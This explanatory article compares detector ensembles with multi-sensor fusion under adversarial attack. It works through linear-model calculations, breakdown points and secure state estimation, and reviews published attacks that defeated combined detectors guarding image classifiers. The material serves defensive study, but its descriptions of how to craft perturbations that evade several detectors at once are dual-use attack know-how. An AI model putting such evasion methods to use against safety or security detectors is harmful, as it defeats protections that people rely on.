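# Combining Data Sources and Combining Models: How Multi-Input Fusion and Detector Ensembles Differ Under Attack

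## Several models on one input, or several inputs to one decision

An automated detector decides whether something is present, such as a pedestrian on a road, a forgery in a photograph, or an impostor at a login screen. Designers usually combine several calculations to make this decision, because every model makes mistakes and every sensor works badly in some conditions. Two common ways of combining them look similar on a diagram but behave differently when someone tries to deceive the system.

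A car that brakes for pedestrians can combine several models or several sensors. In one design, a single camera sends each frame to three image models trained by different teams, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a person. In the other, the car makes one decision from the measurements of a camera, a radar and a LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance with laser beams). A pattern printed on a pedestrian's coat reaches all three models in the first design because they process the same image. In the second, it alters the camera image but leaves the radar echo largely unchanged. Whether the unaffected sensors then prevent a mistake depends on how the car combines the measurements, and with an ordinary method the altered camera image can still cause a wrong decision.

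Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, give the usual reasons for using cameras, LiDAR and radar together. Cameras capture colour and fine detail but struggle at night and in glare. LiDAR maps shapes precisely in the dark but performs worse in heavy rain or fog. Radar works well in bad weather and measures speed well, but has lower resolution. None of these reasons concerns an adversary, and a combination of sensors that handles fog well may still handle deliberately forged input badly.

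### The two designs as formulas

A *detector* is a model that decides whether something is present. A *source* is one input with its own path into the system, such as a camera or a fingerprint reader. Several detectors that work from the same input, and whose outputs the system averages or puts to a vote, form a *model ensemble*. With m models, the averaged version is

F(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is the score of model i, say from 0 for "no person" to 1 for "person", and the sum runs over all m models. The system raises the alarm when F(x) passes a threshold. The x carries no index: there is one input, and every model gets it.

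*Multi-input fusion* computes one decision from several sources:

G(x₁, …, xₖ),

where source j contributes its own xⱼ. G may be anything from a simple vote to a large neural network.

Biometrics, the recognition of people by face, voice or fingerprint, has terms for the same difference. Ross's *An Introduction to Multibiometrics* lists sensors, algorithms, samples, units and traits as things a system can combine. A system that runs three matching programs on one fingerprint scan combines algorithms and is an ensemble, while one that uses a fingerprint and a voice combines traits and is a fusion of two sources. Samples are harder to classify because two pictures from one camera are two inputs, but they count as one source for security purposes, since whoever controls the camera controls both.

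The *backend* is the part of the system that turns the separate scores or features into one decision. In an ensemble it is usually the average and its threshold. In a fusion system its place depends on when the sources meet. Wei and colleagues describe the possibilities with three operations, which take a different order in each case. Let M merge, let E extract features (the intermediate numbers that a network computes from raw data), and let H turn features into an output:

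- early fusion: H(E(M(x₁, …, xₖ)))
- intermediate fusion: H(M(E(x₁), …, E(xₖ)))
- late fusion: M(H(E(x₁)), …, H(E(xₖ)))

Early fusion stacks the raw measurements before the main model starts. Intermediate fusion processes each source separately and then joins the features. Late fusion produces a verdict from each source and then combines the verdicts. Usage varies. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, use "late" for a network that joins features, which Wei and colleagues would call intermediate. In that looser sense, late fusion covers every design that processes each source separately before merging.

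The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the choice of fusion level as an engineering trade-off in which no level is best everywhere. Early fusion needs ample bandwidth and excellent calibration, while late fusion uses little data. For systems under attack, *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) offers the intuition that early fusion lets an altered source influence the features extracted from clean ones, whereas late fusion mostly prevents this. The intuition is reasonable, but the experimental evidence is mixed.

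### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The alteration is usually small. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change the attacker can make, under a stated measure of size. For a photograph, the measure is often the largest change to any single pixel. If δ is the change and ε is the budget, then ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

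Write L for the loss, a number that grows as the system's output departs from the true answer y. The attacker of an ensemble then solves this problem:

choose δ to maximise L((1/m) Σᵢ fᵢ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker of a fusion system solves another:

choose δ₁, …, δₖ to maximise L(G(x₁ + δ₁, …, xₖ + δₖ), y), subject to ‖δⱼ‖ ≤ εⱼ for every source within reach, and δⱼ = 0 for every source out of reach.

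The second problem follows Wang and colleagues, who also add a mask that can limit each change to one region of the input, such as the area of a parked car. This is closer to what an attacker could do with paint or stickers. Without the mask, the attacker may alter every pixel, as someone with access to the data stream could.

An attacker must use the same δ against every fᵢ in the ensemble, and a change that deceives one model may not deceive another. How much harder this makes the attack depends on how similar the models' errors are. Otherwise the task is almost the same as attacking a single model, because F is also a function of x. An attacker who knows all m models can compute which small change raises the loss of the average fastest, just as for one model.

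Fusion instead protects through the sources the attacker cannot change, for which δⱼ = 0. If the attacker can reach every source, this condition never applies, the k inputs amount to one long input, and the two problems have the same form. Nakano, Zuzak and colleagues make a related point in *Trustworthy and Robust Machine Learning for Multimedia*: an attacker of several inputs has every option open to an attacker of one, and more. Setting δⱼ = 0 also requires a physical assumption, such as that nobody can get at the radar's wiring or that a printed coat does not change the radar echo. A *single-source attack* changes only one source. A *multi-source attack* changes two or more, by separate means or through one physical cause, such as an oddly shaped object that alters both the picture and the laser scan.

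Attack budgets make the two designs hard to compare. Wang and colleagues state the camera's budget in colour intensities and the LiDAR's in the metres a point may shift, and they warn that the two are not directly comparable. An attack on a camera–LiDAR system therefore cannot be strictly the same as an attack on an image ensemble.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025), a *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A *black-box* attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. A *gray-box* attacker falls between the two. An attacker without access to the target can also train a substitute model, build an adversarial example against it, and try that example on the real system. *Transfer*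 occurs when an adversarial example succeeds against a model it wasn't built for. An example built against one member of an ensemble may transfer to other members, and one built against a substitute model may transfer to all of them.

An *adaptive attack* is one whose designer knows the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified and restricted only by the stated limits on the attacker. The paper recommends trying many attacks and counting the system as correct on an image only if it withstands all of them. If two attacks fool a system on opposite halves of the images, its accuracy is 50 percent against each attack alone but zero under this scoring. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), adaptive attacks had become the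 accepted test of a defence by 2020, but they can't be automated because each needs tuning to the particular defence.

NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attacker can adapt to a defence without full access to it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which concerns software agents that browse the web, the adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs and decision rules, has no access to its weights, and may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. For an attacker targeting a fusion system, the most useful knowledge is often how the backend works. An attacker who learns that the backend discards any source that differs too much from the others can keep the forgery just within the tolerance.

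### Backends built for an adversary

Most backends are designed for sources that report honestly, if noisily. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) studies what the designer should change when an adversary controls some of the sensors. A backend designed for that case is called a *security-oriented backend*.

Such a backend can limit the influence of any one source, for instance by taking the median of the scores instead of their mean, so that a single extreme value changes the result little. It can also compare sources. If the camera reports a person eight metres ahead, the LiDAR should return points from about the same place. The backend can exclude a source whose reports keep conflicting with the rest, which Kallas calls isolation. It can also withhold the decision, as in a rule Kallas describes that raises the alarm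 if the score is above an upper threshold, declares the scene clear if it is below a lower one, and takes another reading if it is in between.

Statisticians devised that last rule to reduce the number of observations needed, but Kallas notes that with poor data it can stay between the thresholds and never reach a decision. An adversary who controls one source could try to cause this. An ensemble can also withhold a decision. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector in which several models examine different aspects of one image, and uncertain cases go to human analysts. But an ensemble cannot check the image against any other source, so if an altered image deceives all the models in the same way, their agreement will look like confidence.

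### Hiding something real, inventing something false

Attackers try to make an object detector either miss an object or report a false one. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) calls the first a *hiding attack* and the second, in which the attacker specifies the object to be reported, an *appearing attack*. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian, and notes that an adversarial patch may hide an object even when the two are far apart in the image. An appearing attack could make the same vehicle brake hard for a pedestrian who isn't there. Changing an object's label combines the two attacks, as *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023) observes, because the true object disappears and a false one takes its place. In older radar terms, a hiding attack causes a *missed detection* and an appearing attack causes a *false alarm*.

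The simplest backends count alarms. Under the OR rule, any detector can raise the alarm, so a false alarm takes only one detector's error, while a miss requires all of them to err (*Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks with Imperfect Sensing and Communication*, 2015). The AND rule requires all detectors to agree, which reverses these conditions. A k-of-n rule falls between the two, requiring at least k of the n detectors to report.

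| Rule, with n detectors | Detectors to deceive in order to hide an object | Detectors to deceive in order to invent one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | n | 1 |
| At least k must report | n − k + 1 | k |
| All must agree | 1 | n |

In every row the two numbers add up to n + 1, so changing k to make hiding harder makes inventing easier by the same number of detectors. With three detectors and a majority rule, either attack must fool two detectors.

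For an ensemble, the number of detectors in the table may mean little, because the same δ enters all of them and could change the output of two or three at once. In a late-fusion system with one detector per source, that number is how many sources the attacker has to reach. The same "two of three" can therefore mean one printed pattern in the first car and two separate intrusions in the second.

This trade-off exists even without an attacker. In *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, Daugman considers two hypothetical, independent identity tests. The weak one wrongly accepts 1 in 100 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine users, while the strong one makes each error once in 1,000 cases. If 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users try a system that accepts anyone who passes either test, it wrongly accepts 1,099 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 genuine user. If the system requires both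 tests, it wrongly accepts 1 impostor and wrongly rejects 1,099 genuine users. Either combination makes 1,100 errors, whereas the strong test alone would make 200. Daugman recommends adjusting the thresholds of the separate tests when combining them.

### Why accuracy on ordinary data does not settle the question

These calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the detectors err independently. If three detectors each miss one pedestrian in ten, independently of one another, a majority of them misses only about 2.8 in a hundred, because two detectors seldom miss the same pedestrian. But an attacker searches for a coat, angle or sticker that makes two detectors fail together. If the search succeeds, it doesn't matter how rare that case is among ordinary pedestrians. Kallas makes a similar distinction between an adversary who floods a sensor network with random reports and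 one who sends specific false reports to force a particular wrong decision.

Tuning a backend for ordinary data can make an attack easier. For independent detectors with known error rates, Kallas gives the Chair–Varshney rule as the optimal method. It weights each report by the logarithm of the detector's reliability and adds up the results. According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), plain counting agrees with this rule only under certain conditions, including that the detectors are equally reliable. Suppose one sensor errs in 1 percent of cases, in both directions, and two others err in 10 percent. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and both errors equally serious, the good sensor gets a weight of about 4.6 and the others about 2.2 each, so the good sensor always decides the result. The weighted rule then errs in 1 percent of cases and a plain majority in about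 1.2 percent, so a test on ordinary data would favour the weighted rule. If an attacker takes over the good sensor and makes it report the opposite of the truth, the weighted rule is wrong every time, while the majority is wrong only when at least one of the other two sensors errs, which is 19 percent of cases.

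## How far one manipulation reaches: a worked calculation

This section uses a small linear model to calculate the difference between the two designs. Real detectors are far more complicated, but a reader can check every step of this calculation by hand.

### Three detectors, one input

Let each detector multiply every number in the input by a weight and add up the results:

fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ,

where wᵢ is the list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. The detector reports a person when the score is above zero. Give every weight vector length 1, so that moving the input a distance d straight along wᵢ changes the score by exactly d. Distance here is the L2 measure, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual pixels. On a clean picture of a pedestrian every detector scores +2, and this lead over the threshold is its margin. To hide the pedestrian from one detector, an attacker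 has to change the picture by just over 2, and the most efficient direction is −wᵢ.

Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between any two detectors' weight vectors, which we take to be the same for every pair. It measures how much the detectors rely on the same features. The detectors are identical at ρ = 1, while at ρ = 0 their weight vectors are perpendicular, so pushing an input directly against one does not change the other detectors' scores.

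The average of m such detectors is again a linear detector, with weights w̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ wᵢ. Its squared length is

‖w̄‖² = (m + m(m − 1)ρ) / m² = (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m,

because each of the m vectors multiplied by itself gives 1, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors gives ρ. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so w̄ is shorter than 1 and the average score reacts less to a given change than a single detector does. The margin of the average is still 2. The change the attacker needs is therefore

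d = 2 / ‖w̄‖ = 2 · √( m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ).

With three detectors and ρ = 0.6, d is 2.34, which is 17 percent more than for one detector. At ρ = 0 it is 3.46, and at ρ = 1 it is 2, so three copies of one model add nothing. Using ten detectors at ρ = 0.6 raises d only to 2.50, and it stays below 2.58 however many are added, because the square root approaches 1/√ρ as m grows. Halving ρ to 0.3 with only three detectors raises d to 2.74, which is why some designers train ensembles specifically to lower ρ. With three weight vectors, the lowest possible ρ is −0.5, but at that value the vectors cancel completely and the average score is +2 for every picture, including one of an empty road.

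Requiring the attacker to fool all three detectors, rather than just their average, does not make the attack any larger in this model. The smallest change that fools the average moves the picture along −w̄, which makes the same angle with every wᵢ, so all three scores fall together and reach zero when the change reaches size 2.34. A two-of-three majority can be fooled with a smaller change, because the attacker pushes against only two detectors. Their scores reach zero at 2 · √(2 / (1 + ρ)) = 2.24, while the third still detects a person with a score of +0.5. Fooling a single detector takes a change of size 2, so requiring the attacker to fool all three instead of one makes the attack only 17 percent larger.

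These figures assume an attacker who knows all the weights. An attacker who knows only the first detector and pushes against w₁ lowers each of the other scores by 0.6 per unit of change. When the first detector fails, the other scores are still +0.8, and the attacker must increase the change to 3.33 units to make those detectors fail too. At ρ = 0, such an attack never transfers.

*TRS* (2021) gives the corresponding theory for neural networks. The gradient of the loss replaces the weight vector. It measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes, and it differs from picture to picture. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that a targeted attack built against one model also works on another. Simplified, the bound is C − k√(1 − S), where S is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs, and C and k are positive constants that depend on the budget,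 the models' error rates and the success of the original attack. The bound rises as the gradients get closer to parallel. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a similar bound from the average cosine over the data, which a researcher can estimate from a sample.

However, perpendicular gradients alone do not prevent transfer. *TRS* shows two models whose gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere but whose decision boundaries (the surfaces where their answers change) lie very close together, so an attack that crosses one boundary easily crosses the other. A guarantee of low transfer also requires *smooth* models, whose gradients change slowly as the input changes. A linear detector is perfectly smooth because its gradient never changes, but real networks are not, so the figure of 3.46 at ρ = 0 is optimistic for them.

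### Three sources, one of them false

Each detector now has its own source: a camera, a radar or a LiDAR. Each gives the same pedestrian a score of +2. The attacker can reach only the camera but can lower that detector's score to −10.

| Backend | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2 + 2 − 10) / 3 | −2 | wrong |
| Median | middle of −10, 2, 2 | +2 | right |
| Mean of scores clipped to ±3 | (2 + 2 − 3) / 3 | +0.33 | right |

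All three backends receive the same evidence, and two of the three sources are unmanipulated in every row. The mean fails because nothing limits what one source can contribute. Any camera score below −4 would have been enough to flip the result, and using ten sources instead of three would only lower that threshold to −18.

The median does not depend on how extreme the false score is, so −10,000 would have done no more harm than −10. Clipping limits the false score's effect, but whether the limit is enough depends on the scores from the uncompromised sources. If rain lowers the radar and LiDAR scores to +1 each, the clipped mean is (1 + 1 − 3) / 3 = −0.33, which is wrong, while the median is +1. A tighter clip would fix this case but would discard more of the evidence from a confident, uncompromised source. The median also fails if the radar, without being attacked, wrongly scores −0.5 while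 the attacker controls the camera. The middle score is then −0.5, and the car fails to detect the pedestrian.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians compare such rules by their *breakdown point*, which is the share of the inputs an adversary must corrupt to move the output arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation and the finite-sample version to work by Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. *Robust Statistics*, the standard textbook by Huber and Ronchetti, devotes a chapter to the finite-sample version. The Mathematical Association of America's contents list for the book shows a section in that chapter titled "Malicious versus Stochastic Breakdown".

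For the mean of n inputs the breakdown point is 1/n, since one false input is enough to break it. For the median of three it is 2/3, and for large samples it approaches 1/2. Some papers instead define the breakdown point as the largest share of false inputs that a rule can tolerate. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) uses this definition, which gives 0 for the mean and 1/3 for the median of three. The two conventions differ by exactly one input. Under both, the median tolerates ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ false inputs (the brackets mean rounding down): one of three, still one of four, and two of five.

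If q of 2q + 1 scores are false, the median still stays within the range of the honest scores, whatever the attacker sends. The median has q scores on each side of it. If it were above every honest score, all q + 1 honest scores would have to be below it, but there is room for only q. By the same argument, it can't be below every honest score.

*Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, proves that no averaging rule can tolerate corruption of half its inputs if its output rises by a constant whenever all its inputs rise by that constant. Suppose half the inputs are near 0 and half are near 100. The truth may be near 0 and an adversary raised the second half, or it may be near 100 and he lowered the first. A rule that tolerated this much corruption would have to output a value near 0 in one case and near 100 in the other,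 from identical data.

This theorem does not apply to the clipped mean, but only because the clipped mean always stays between −3 and +3, so nobody can move it arbitrarily far, even by corrupting every source. The MIT notes make the same point about any bounded rule. Two false sources would still bring the clipped mean in the example to (2 − 3 − 3) / 3 = −1.33 and hide the pedestrian. A high breakdown point is therefore not enough to judge a detector by. The designer has to work out how many sources an attacker must corrupt to push the result across the threshold. In this example, it takes two for the median and the clipped mean, and one for the plain mean.

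### Why outvoting q liars takes 2q + 1 sources

False sources may coordinate and all report the same false information. To outvote q of them, a system needs at least q + 1 honest sources that agree, or 2q + 1 sources in total. It therefore needs at least three sources to outvote one false source, and five to outvote two.

A more sophisticated method than voting does not get around this. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) studied a physical system, such as a chemical plant, whose state changes according to known linear equations. Several sensors measure the system without noise, but an attacker can make a fixed, unknown set of q sensors report anything. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a computer can always recover the true state if and only if any two different states would produce different readings at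 more than 2q sensors.

The proof constructs one set of readings with two possible explanations. Suppose only 2q sensors can distinguish state a from state b, and they are split into two groups of q. The first group reports what it would in state a, and the second reports what it would in state b. Either the state is a and the attacker controls the second group, or the state is b and the attacker controls the first. Both explanations involve q false sensors and fit the readings perfectly, so no algorithm can choose between them. The number of false sensors that can be corrected is therefore always less than half the total, although for almost all systems of this kind it is as large as that limit allows.

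With two sources, one of which may be compromised, each group in this argument has a single member. If the camera shows a pedestrian and the LiDAR shows an empty road, the backend can detect the conflict but can't determine whether an attacker forged the camera image or blinded the LiDAR. In general, q + 1 redundant sources are enough to detect a conflict, because at least one is uncompromised and will contradict false data, but resolving the conflict takes 2q + 1. The OR and AND rules resolve such conflicts, but each lets a single forged source cause one kind of error. Outside knowledge can sometimes break the tie, for example when one of the two readings is physically impossible.

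*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that can recover the state with more than half of the sensors under attack, but only "under proper conditions". This does not contradict the rule, because Fawzi and colleagues require recovery from every attack the intruder could choose. A majority of false sensors whose reports all fit one false state would still defeat any method that relies only on sensor reports. The 2025 paper argues that an attacker will find it very hard to create the conditions under which its methods fail. That may be true in many plants, but it is a weaker assurance than one based on a count of attacked sensors.

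Noise makes the rule harder to apply because two honest sensors never agree exactly, so a backend cannot simply look for the two that match. In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) consider three noisy sensors that track one changing number, with one sensor under attack. For each of the three possible pairs, their algorithm assumes both sensors are honest and runs a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. It then checks over a long stretch of time whether each sensor's deviations from the estimate are as small as ordinary noise would make them, and accepts a pair that passes.

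The accepted pair may include the false sensor, but it also includes at least one honest one, and a false sensor that stays consistent with an honest one for long enough can do little damage. Mishra and colleagues prove that, over a long enough window, the average error will very probably be at most that of the least accurate pair of honest sensors plus an arbitrarily small amount. Collecting enough readings takes time. A plant operator may have thousands to spare, but a car that has to brake for a pedestrian has only a few frames.

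### The median on an ensemble

The median protects three sources from one false score, but on the three image models it is slightly easier to fool than the plain average. The median of the models' scores falls below zero as soon as two of them do, so it gives the same result as a two-of-three majority vote. The attacker therefore needs a change of only 2.24, compared with 2.34 for the average. A change of 4.67 along −w̄ moves all three scores from +2 to −2, which makes the median −2 as well.

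This result is consistent with the median's guarantee, which covers only one corrupted score in three. With separate sources, it can be reasonable to assume that an attacker corrupts at most one score, but in an ensemble one changed input can corrupt them all.

The next table gives the total L2 change the attacker must exceed in each situation. All detectors start at +2, and for separate sources the total covers all the inputs he changes.

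| What the attacker can change | Mean of three | Median of three |
|---|---|---|
| One shared input, ρ = 0.6 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| One shared input, ρ = 0 | 3.46 | 2.83 |
| All of three separate sources | 3.46 | 2.83 |
| One of three separate sources | 6 | no change is enough |

The two middle rows are equal because an attacker who can change all three inputs is in effect changing one long input. Each detector has nonzero weights only on its own part of that input, so any two weight vectors are perpendicular and ρ is 0. Three sources therefore protect against this attacker exactly as well as an ideally diverse ensemble does.

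The last row is the only one where the choice of backend determines whether a large enough forgery can succeed. With the mean it can, although the attacker has to push one score down by 6 instead of 2. With the median, no forgery of a single source succeeds, whatever its size. This protection requires both a limit on how many votes one attack can reach and a rule that uses that limit. A plain mean over three sources lacks such a rule, and a median over three image models lacks the limit, because one attack can reach all three votes.

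### What the linear model leaves out

**Non-linear models.** Results in *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) help check whether the ensemble half of the calculation carries over to real networks. The researchers trained two image networks from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and averaged their outputs. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. After a 20-step attack, the pair still classified 38 percent of the photographs correctly, against 9 percent for a single network. After 500 steps of the same attack, the pair was down to 2 percent and the single network to 4. This fits the linear model, where an attacker with a budget of 4 can succeed whether the attack needs 2 or 2.34, though a short, clumsy search may miss it. Two networks trained jointly against attacks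 on their average kept 52 percent, so the result counts against ordinary averaging but not every ensemble.

In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), Deng and Mu prove that two non-linear networks combined by average or maximum have a lower expected error than a single network on pairs of examples that lie close together but belong to different classes. The proof assumes that the networks have limited curvature and already do tolerably well on such pairs. It doesn't establish how much further an attacker must move a picture to fool both networks, and it gives no guarantee against an attack on a shared input.

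The result also depends on how the size of the change is measured. If the budget limits the largest change to any one pixel, an attacker facing a linear detector needs a budget equal to the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and ρ alone no longer determines the gain from averaging.

Suppose the three image models have unequal margins of +1, +2 and +3, again with ρ = 0.6. Their average is still 2, so fooling it still takes a push of 2.34. A push of 2 against the middle detector also lowers the weakest one's score by 1.2, which is enough to fool both. A push of 2 is therefore enough to fool a majority vote, the same as for a single detector with an average margin. Fooling all three now takes 3.01. Earlier, fooling all three took the same push as fooling the average only because the margins were equal.

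**Unequal difficulty of access.** The 2q + 1 rule treats all sources as equally hard to reach. An attacker will choose the easiest, so a majority vote of three sources is only as secure as the two that are easiest to corrupt together. A printed pattern that costs no more than a coat may fool the camera, while attacking the radar requires special equipment. Fawzi and colleagues also note that an attack on a sensor may really be an attack on the link that carries its readings. If three sensors share one unprotected cable, an intruder on that cable can corrupt all three, so they should be counted as one source. The L2 totals in the table also combine colours and distances, although these have no common unit.

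The three sources in the example all measured the same thing, but real sensors often don't. A camera may recognise a pedestrian whom a radar registers only as a moving object. Suppose any θ sensors together can determine the state but fewer cannot. Mishra and colleagues show that recovering the state when k sensors are attacked then requires at least 2k + θ sensors. Fully redundant sensors have θ = 1, so the requirement is again 2k + 1. If θ = 2, recovering from one attacked sensor requires four sensors. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) states the matching condition for non-linear systems, which is that when M of N sensors are under attack, any N − 2M of them must be enough to determine the state. A camera, a radar and a LiDAR satisfy this for one attacked sensor only if each could determine on its own whether someone is in the road.

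## Three detectors guarding one image classifier

By 2017, researchers had proposed several defences of image classifiers against adversarial examples, and others had broken many of them. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) ran what they believed was the first systematic test of whether weak defences would be strong together. They tested three combinations of published defences. All three were ensembles, because every part of each combination worked from the same image.

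One combination used three detectors to protect a single classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Each detector checks only whether someone has tampered with the photograph, so the attacker has to make the classifier choose a wrong class without setting off any of the three.

### Three detectors and the any-alarm rule

Gong's detector is a second neural network that learns to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. Metzen's detector learns the same task but takes its input from the classifier's inner layers instead of the pixels. Feinman's detector estimates how close the image's features in the classifier's last hidden layer are to those of training images of the same class. It flags the image if few training images are nearby.

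He and colleagues used the OR rule, rejecting an image if any of the three detectors flagged it. This rule increases false alarms. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports that a detector of Gong's type had to reject 40 percent of ordinary photographs to catch 70 percent of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. The best version of Metzen's detector that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent and rejected 28 percent of ordinary photographs. With these settings, the OR rule would reject at least 40 percent of ordinary photographs.

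Carlini and Wagner had also attacked each detector individually. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew about Gong's detector needed less than 5 percent more distortion than against the classifier alone. Metzen's detector raised the required distortion by 34 percent, from 0.169 to 0.227.

### One function for the optimiser

To attack the classifier and the detectors at once, He and colleagues turned them into a single function. Let F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's raw score for class i, with N classes in all, and let Dⱼ(x) be the raw score of detector j, which is above zero when that detector raises the alarm. The any-alarm rule then depends only on the highest detector score, D(x) = maxⱼ Dⱼ(x). The combined function G has one extra class, which means "adversarial":

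- G(x)ᵢ = F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes
- G(x)ᵢ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ F(x)ⱼ for the extra class, i = N + 1

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8 and the detectors give −2, −0.5 and +0.25. Then D(x) is 0.25 and the extra class gets 1.25 × 8 = 10, which beats 8, so G rejects the image. If the attacker lowers the third detector's score to −0.1, the extra class gets only 7.2 and the image passes. (This works as long as the classifier's highest score is positive.)

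G has the same form as any other classifier, so an attack on ordinary classifiers also works on G. He and colleagues used one that searches for an altered image x′ with the smallest value of

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(G(x′)),

where J is a penalty for failing to produce the wrong answer the attacker wants, and c sets its weight against the size of the change. If the wanted answer is one of the N ordinary classes, a successful image is misclassified and sets off no detector. Carlini and Wagner had devised G for a single detector. They kept it mostly linear because no value of c works well when the penalty varies by several orders of magnitude. To extend the method to three detectors, He and colleagues only had to take the maximum of their scores.

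Fooling the classifier alone required an L2 distortion of 0.11, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Adding all three detectors raised this to 0.18, an increase that He and colleagues give as 60 percent. A distortion of 0.18 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) would change each number by about 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The change is imperceptible, according to He and colleagues.

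The 60 percent is higher than the 34 percent that Metzen's detector achieved alone, so the other two detectors may have helped. But the comparison is rough because the undefended networks in the two papers started from different distortions.

### Why the attacks transferred so unevenly

He et al. suspected that transfer made the attack easier. They built adversarial examples against one detector at a time and counted how often these also fooled the other two.

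| Attack built against | Fools Gong | Fools Metzen | Fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Attacks on Gong's or Metzen's detector nearly always fooled Feinman's too, but the reverse was rare. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest a reason. They made adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 without trying to evade Feinman's detector, and in 80 percent of cases the detector scored the altered image as more natural than the original. Almost any adversarial example will therefore get past it. An attack aimed at this detector needs to do little more than fool the classifier, so the result is close to an ordinary adversarial example, which Gong's and Metzen's detectors were trained to recognise.

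Attacks transferred between Gong's and Metzen's detectors about half the time, so one would often catch an attacker who had prepared only for the other. He et al. conclude that transfer explains why the combination adds so little, but their table supports this only in part, because both very high transfer rates involve a detector that barely works on these photographs. The attack on G doesn't need transfer, because at each step the optimiser can push down whichever detector's score is highest.

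### Feature squeezing and the specialists

The Gong, Metzen and Feinman detectors were not designed to complement one another, unlike the parts of the other two combinations.

The first detector was *feature squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). In the version that He and colleagues attacked, one classifier processes three versions of a picture: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The system compares the three lists of class probabilities and rejects the picture if any two differ by more than a threshold. All three versions come from a picture that the attacker controls, so they are not independent sources, even though the system compares them as if they were.

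The second was the *ensemble of specialists*, by Abbasi and Gagné. It uses 21 classifiers to recognize the ten handwritten digits in MNIST. One is a generalist that knows all ten digits, and the rest are specialists, two for each digit. One of the two knows the digits that adversarial examples most often turn that digit into, and the other knows the remaining digits. If the generalist and every specialist that knows a digit agree on it, the ensemble returns that digit. Otherwise all the classifiers vote, and the ensemble flags the image as suspicious if the winner's share of the vote is low. Abbasi and Gagné expected that no attacker could fool all the relevant classifiers at once. To attack the ensemble, He et al. added up the penalties of every classifier that knew the digit they wanted. They found a successful adversarial image for every original, and each one received a unanimous vote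 for the wrong digit.

The table gives the average L2 distortion in each experiment. The two undefended figures for CIFAR-10 differ because He and colleagues used the network from each defence's own paper.

| Combination | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
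| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |

Attacking each combination took more distortion than attacking an undefended classifier, and the specialists raised the distortion by 81.2 percent. Adding smoothing to colour reduction helped much less. On MNIST it raised the distortion by 23.3 percent, and on CIFAR-10 the combined scheme was easier to beat than colour reduction alone.

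The extra check probably didn't help the attacker. The figures show the smallest change that the search found, which may not be the smallest that exists. Colour reduction rounds pixel values, so a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output and the optimiser gets no gradient to follow. He and colleagues had to restart the search from random points and could have missed smaller changes, so 0.945 may well be too high. The two tasks also differ, because beating colour reduction alone requires the reduced copy to be misclassified, while the combined detector only checks that the three lists of probabilities are similar. A reduced copy that is narrowly classified correctly can therefore still pass.

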